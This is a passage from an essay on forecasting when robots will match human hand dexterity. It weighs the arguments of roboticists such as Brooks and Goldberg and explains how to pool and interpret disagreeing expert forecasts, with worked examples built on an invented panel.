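| Expert | Simulation works by 2032 (q) | Pass if it works (h) | Pass if it doesn't (l) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| D, doubting simulation | 5% | 80% | 6% | 10% |
| D, doubting that simulation is enough | 80% | 11% | 6% | 10% |

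In the second row, A and D nearly agree about what successful simulation would lead to but disagree about whether it will succeed, and by 2032 they will know who was right. In the third row, they agree about simulation but disagree about what else a hand needs. The organiser could not tell from the overall forecasts where they disagree.

The last thing to check is whether experts have a stake in their forecasts. The simplest test is to compare people with similar expertise but different stakes, such as university and company engineers who work on the same kind of robot hand. Another is to see who will put a probability on record for later scoring. Statements against a speaker's interest also deserve extra weight, though it can be hard to tell where that interest lies. Fortune (2025) reports that doubts were common even at a humanoid conference meant to build enthusiasm. One doubter, Cosima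 du Pasquier, who said the field had a very big hill to climb, had just founded a company that gives robots a sense of touch, and she described the people at the conference as her first customers. Her doubt may have served her interest, because she would have little to sell them if robot hands worked well without touch.

Brooks discloses that his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will supposedly take most jobs within two years. A late forecast for humanoids therefore suits his business. That is a reason to examine his argument separately from his date, since the argument can be sound even if he benefits from it.

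### The case for late dates

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, does not expect humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years. He names dexterity as the main obstacle and bases his case on the lack of training data. The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) gives his estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that companies use to train large language models. Robots have no comparable stock of recorded movement.

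The estimate is reasonable as a rough figure. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would get through about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years, or about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) puts the training data of today's biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens. But he gives only 300 billion for GPT-3, the 2020 model that could already write fluent English. The same reader would finish those in about 1,700 years, so the gap is almost 60 times smaller if robots need only as much experience as GPT-3 did.

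A hundred thousand years of data, or 876 million hours, need not take a hundred thousand years to collect, because many robots can record at once.

| Invented source of data | Hours recorded per year | Time to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, each steering a robot for 2,000 hours a year | 20 million | 44 years |
| 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 73 million | 12 years |
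| 1 million robots working 20 hours a day | 7.3 billion | about 6 weeks |

Goldberg proposes moving down this table. Engineers would use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell, then collect data while it works. Waymo does this with its taxis, and Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, does it with parcel sorters. But nobody will buy a million robots until they are useful.

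An hour of robot data may also be worth less than an hour of reading. Potter believes that only a fraction of the recordings from remotely operated robots are useful for training. The data can also be repetitive, since a parcel-sorting robot's thousandth hour is much like the one before it. Vedder explains in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that adding web pages, by contrast, kept improving language models because almost every new page contained something new.

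Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, however much of it they have. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip, and the muscles and tendons also sense force. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla have said they train their robots mainly on video of people working, which doesn't record touch or force.

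He illustrates the point with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The films show that fingertip touch matters a great deal for speed, which any parity test measures. They are weaker evidence that a machine needs touch, because the woman did eventually light the match, and her lifelong habits relied on touch, whereas a robot could learn from the start to rely on its cameras.

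Brooks also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which people cite as successes of learning from raw data, all learned from signals that engineers had first put into a suitable form. Speech programs, for instance, cut sound into short frames and split it by frequency, using methods that began in telephone engineering. People had long known how to record sound, pictures and writing and send them over long distances. Nobody has comparable technology for touch, so robot learning lacks a starting point that the other fields had.

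*14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists several obstacles. Some robot hands have 27 degrees of freedom (separate ways joints can move), slightly more than a human hand, but none combines this with human sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors do not survive heavy use. Robots must also find objects in clutter, plan a sequence of steps, recover from surprises such as a stuck bolt, and know how a particular household likes things done. Newman warns that a demonstration video may show the only success in 100 attempts.

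A long list of obstacles suggests a late date because a machine must overcome all of them. If five independent obstacles each have an 80% chance of being overcome by 2040, the chance that all five will be is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But one advance, such as a better learning method, could remove several together. Newman's list is also for a general-purpose worker, while the dexterity test takes place at a table, so a machine can pass it without climbing stairs or finding things in someone's kitchen.

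### The case for early dates

People who expect dexterity sooner usually start from robot foundation models. These large models learn from recordings of many tasks, and engineers then adapt them to a particular job. Vedder argues that robot learning will develop as language models did. A model would first imitate a huge number of examples, then improve by trial and error in simulated scenes built from real ones. In May 2025, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT defended the data-driven side in a public debate that Goldberg moderated. Rus argued that physical models are clean in controlled settings but fail outside them, so robots need experience to adapt (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

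However, an argument about method is not a forecast of a date. OODA Loop's *Why the humanoid workforce is running late* describes a talk in Boston in which Rus rejected the idea that large fleets of humanoids are already useful in factories and warehouses. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes the view that settling the matter may take decades and that the field will probably need both data and models. An organiser who assumed that everyone on the data side expects an early date would misrepresent some of them.

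The best evidence for simulation comes from walking robots. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says the humanoids at RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, have suddenly improved. They fall less often and no longer need people following them around. He credits better hardware, better algorithms, and controllers that learn to walk in simulation before engineers move them to real robots. If the same combination works for hands, the data gap matters much less, because a computer can run thousands of simulated hands at once.

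Goldberg replies that simulation has worked for running and backflips but not for useful work with the hands. This is plausible because a foot touches firm ground at a few points, whereas fingers touch a crumpled shirt at many points that shift as the cloth bends, and a small error in the simulated friction can determine whether the shirt slips. Biswas is optimistic about the trend, but he also says that working humanoids do not exist today, so his view is compatible with Goldberg's account of the present.

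Forecasters who expect early dates can answer Brooks with an example from his own essay. Most researchers, including Brooks, had expected language to require experience of the physical world, but language models succeeded without it. Enough data might make up for a lack of touch too. Brooks would answer that language models had the right data, since text contains words, while a film of a hand does not contain the forces. These forecasters can reply that a robot can estimate some forces from how hard its motors are working, and that laboratories are starting to record more. In one such project at MIT, which Brooks describes, a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and does tasks with that hand while its touch sensors collect data.

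Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, raises the possibility that AI could do the engineering itself. Today people have to assemble separate programs for seeing, grasping, planning and recovering from mistakes whenever a robot gets a new job. If AI writes and tests those programs, the robot may need far fewer recordings. Lorica has in mind jobs where the workplace stays the same but the objects vary, as in the example dexterity test. A machine might therefore pass the test years before any robot is a competent housekeeper. People who expect a later date can object that better programs do not add sensors to a hand that lacks them, and that commercial work requires speed and reliability as well as success.

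Falling hardware costs are a weaker argument. More than 100 companies now make humanoids, by Goldberg's count, and competition should lower prices. But Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's reply that machines which lift real loads cannot shrink as computer chips did. Brooks thinks today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, so prices might fall to a quarter of today's level. A laboratory could then buy four times as many robots, but it would still have to pay the people who operate them during training. The robot's price does not affect the result of a laboratory dexterity test, so cheap hardware matters more for a question about machines on sale.

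Both sides expected robots to fold towels, so robots that do this don't settle the argument. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who explained that towel folding needs only a hand that opens and closes and is accurate to within a few centimetres, with no sense of touch. A more useful question would be whether, by the end of 2029, a robot trained without touch data can take a match from a full box and light it within 14 seconds, in nine of ten attempts. The time limit is twice what the woman needed before the anaesthetic. Vedder's argument implies a fairly high probability of success and Brooks's a low one, so the result would give one side a reason to revise its forecast.

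### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

A pooled forecast of a yes-or-no event combines two kinds of uncertainty. The experts differ from one another, and each of them is unsure. If pᵢ is one expert's probability and P is the average, the total variance splits exactly:

P(1 − P) = average of (pᵢ − P)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the variance between experts and the second is the variance within them. For the five invented experts, P for 2040 is 32.6%, so the total variance is 0.326 × 0.674 = 0.220. A's 70% is 0.374 above the average, and the square of that difference is 0.140. The average of all five squares is 0.062, which is the variance between experts. A's own variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the average over the five is 0.158, which is the variance within experts. Disagreement between experts therefore accounts for 28% of the total.

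The share is 13% for 2030, where all five experts think a pass is unlikely, and 40% for 2060, where their answers range from 10% to 95%. Resolving their disagreement would help little in planning for 2030 but much more in planning for 2060.

The total depends only on the pooled probability. If all five experts had said 32.6%, the total would still be 0.220, but none of it would come from disagreement between experts. If about a third of a large panel were certain of a pass and the rest were certain there would be none, the total would be the same, and all of it would come from disagreement. Persuading a panel to agree on its current average therefore doesn't make the outcome any less uncertain.

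Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in LEAP forecasts to differences between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty, across all the questions that let people express uncertainty. On one question, a quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs that AI had discovered, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

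The share of variance that lies between experts depends on the type of question, so the invented panel's 28% does not show that it agrees more than LEAP does. Suppose each member of some panel describes the date of parity with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of ten years, and that the members' middle dates follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the date is then between experts, as in LEAP. If the same people instead give the probability of parity by the panel's central year, their answers spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The variance of those answers is 1/12, or 0.083, out of a total of 0.25, so the share between experts is only a third, even though their beliefs are the same. An organiser should compare shares only between questions of the same type.

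### When experts are far apart

Critics sometimes say that a forecast is worthless if the experts behind it disagree widely, and they are partly right. If five experts predict 2035, 2040, 2050, 2065 and 2090, at most one or two of them can be close, and anyone who trusts a single expert will probably be wrong by more than a decade.

But the mean of those dates, 2056, may still be close. If parity arrives in 2052, the mean is off by four years, and only the expert who said 2050 is closer. If parity arrives in 2035, the mean is off by 21 years, and only the two latest forecasts are worse. Averaging forecasts therefore does not guarantee accuracy on a single question.

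For probabilities there is a firmer result. Under the Brier score, in which lower is better, the average expert's score equals the pooled forecast's score plus the variance between experts:

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (P − o)² + average of (pᵢ − P)²

If no machine has passed the dexterity test by 2040, the five experts score 0.168 on average and their pooled forecast scores 0.106. If a machine has passed, the scores are 0.516 and 0.454. In both cases the pooled forecast is better by 0.062, which is the variance between the experts' forecasts. Someone who cannot tell which expert is best, and would otherwise pick one at random, should expect a better score from the pooled forecast, and its advantage grows as the experts disagree more.

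The pool can score worse than most of the experts on a single question. If no machine passes by 2040, for example, C, D and E would all score better than the pool. But the pool beats the average expert on every question, and an expert can stay ahead of it over many questions only by being repeatedly on the right side.

A wide range can also be correct. If the evidence is consistent with dexterity parity in either 2032 or 2080, a narrow range would mislead. The right standard is how often such ranges contain the outcome, which should be eight times in ten for 80% ranges. Wide ranges can be useful too. The invented panel gives only a 10% chance of a pass by 2030, so a company with a three-year lease can probably ignore the matter.

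Disagreement ruins a forecast when the experts have answered different questions. If one expert predicts when machines will fold towels and another predicts when they will replace plumbers, the average of their dates is not a forecast of either event.

### When nearly everyone agrees

In October 2025, about 3,000 people at a robotics conference in Hangzhou, China, voted on whether humanoids would replace most human workers. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, an interview with Goldberg, reports that about 80% voted no before a debate and about 90% afterwards. Because the vote was about replacing workers, it does not establish a near-consensus among roboticists that robot hands will stay clumsy until 2050.

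The deadline is uncertain. Nautilus gives it as 2050, but Robohub announced the motion as "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers", which is also the title of the later article by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026). A voter who took "soon" to mean ten years could vote no while expecting humanoids to replace most workers in 2045.

People could also vote no for many reasons unrelated to dexterity, even if they expected machines to match human dexterity in 2032. They might think that wheeled or special-purpose robots will do the work, that humanoids will cost more than wages, as one panellist argued, or that machines will replace many workers but fewer than half.

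If the same people voted both times, the yes side shrank from about 600 to 300 during the debate. Goldberg credits the change mainly to Andra Keay of Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry group, who argued that US unemployment had stayed roughly constant through the arrival of the car, the computer and the mobile phone. Her argument contains no information about what robots can do.

It isn't a strong argument about replacement either. Unemployment has varied widely, reaching about 25% in the 1930s. Even a stable rate would show only that displaced workers found other jobs. Machines took over most American farm work in the twentieth century without leaving most of the population unemployed. The vote therefore measured opinions about jobs at least as much as about technology.

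A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show how sure people are. Suppose everyone votes yes if they think the event is more likely than not, and no otherwise. If 80% vote no, the group's average probability could be anywhere between 10% and 60%, and if 90% vote no, it could be between 5% and 55%. So the average could be close to even odds despite the apparent consensus, and it might not have fallen during the debate.

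The size of the audience adds less than it seems to. Han, Guo and Wang (2026), in *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration*, report that 56% of the conference's 8,004 registered participants were students. Many of them learn from the same papers and professors, and everyone in the hall heard the same speeches. If n people's errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

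n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 3,000 people and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten.

The interviewer asked Goldberg whether the attendees might share a blind spot, since their careers depend on people taking the field seriously without overhyping it. He said he didn't think so, because the technology is not there yet and the attendees work with robots and know their limitations. That experience is a good reason to believe them about what robots can do now, but a weaker reason to believe them about 2050. People can know a machine's faults well without knowing how quickly engineers will fix them, and those who struggle with the same faults every day may all overestimate how long the faults will last. AI experts also knew the limits of their systems, and most still underestimated recent progress in software. Goldberg may be right about hands, but the vote adds little evidence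 beyond the reasons he gives.

An organiser can look for a shared blind spot by asking each expert privately for a probability and the main reason for it. If 20 experts all say 10% and cite the lack of touch sensors, the forecast rests on one argument, and a durable sensor could overturn it in a year. If their reasons are spread across sensors, training data, motors and wear, no single advance could overturn the forecast.

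### A checklist for a disputed forecast

The organiser who publishes a forecast should do the first five of these things. The last two are for whoever uses it.

1. Print the criteria next to the date and name the comparator. "The median of 100 adults aged 20 to 64, moving blocks and unfamiliar objects" tells the reader far more than "human-level dexterity".
2. Show the full range, including anyone who answered "never". A small panel can publish every answer without names. For a large one, Murphy and colleagues give the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts.
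3. Give the pooled forecast and the variance between and within experts for each year.
4. State what the experts' interests are and whether clearer wording or shared evidence narrowed the range.
5. For each camp, name a result that would change its forecast and the year by which it could appear.
6. If the experts agree, count their separate reasons as well as their votes.
7. Work out the best decision under the lowest, the pooled and the highest forecast.

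Suppose a company is designing a warehouse and can pay extra now to leave room for robot packers. The space will save it $10 million if a machine passes the dexterity test by 2040, assuming that suitable robots then reach the market quickly. Ignoring interest, the company should pay if the probability of a pass by 2040 is higher than the extra cost divided by $10 million.

| Extra cost now | Probability needed | Experts whose forecasts favour paying |
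|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 2% | all five |
| $2 million | 20% | A, B and C |
| $8 million | 80% | none |

At $0.2 million or $8 million, the company can ignore the dispute, because every expert's forecast leads to the same decision. At $2 million, the pooled forecast of 33% justifies paying, but D's and E's forecasts do not. Before paying, the company should find out why D and E are so doubtful, or look for a cheaper design that it can convert later.
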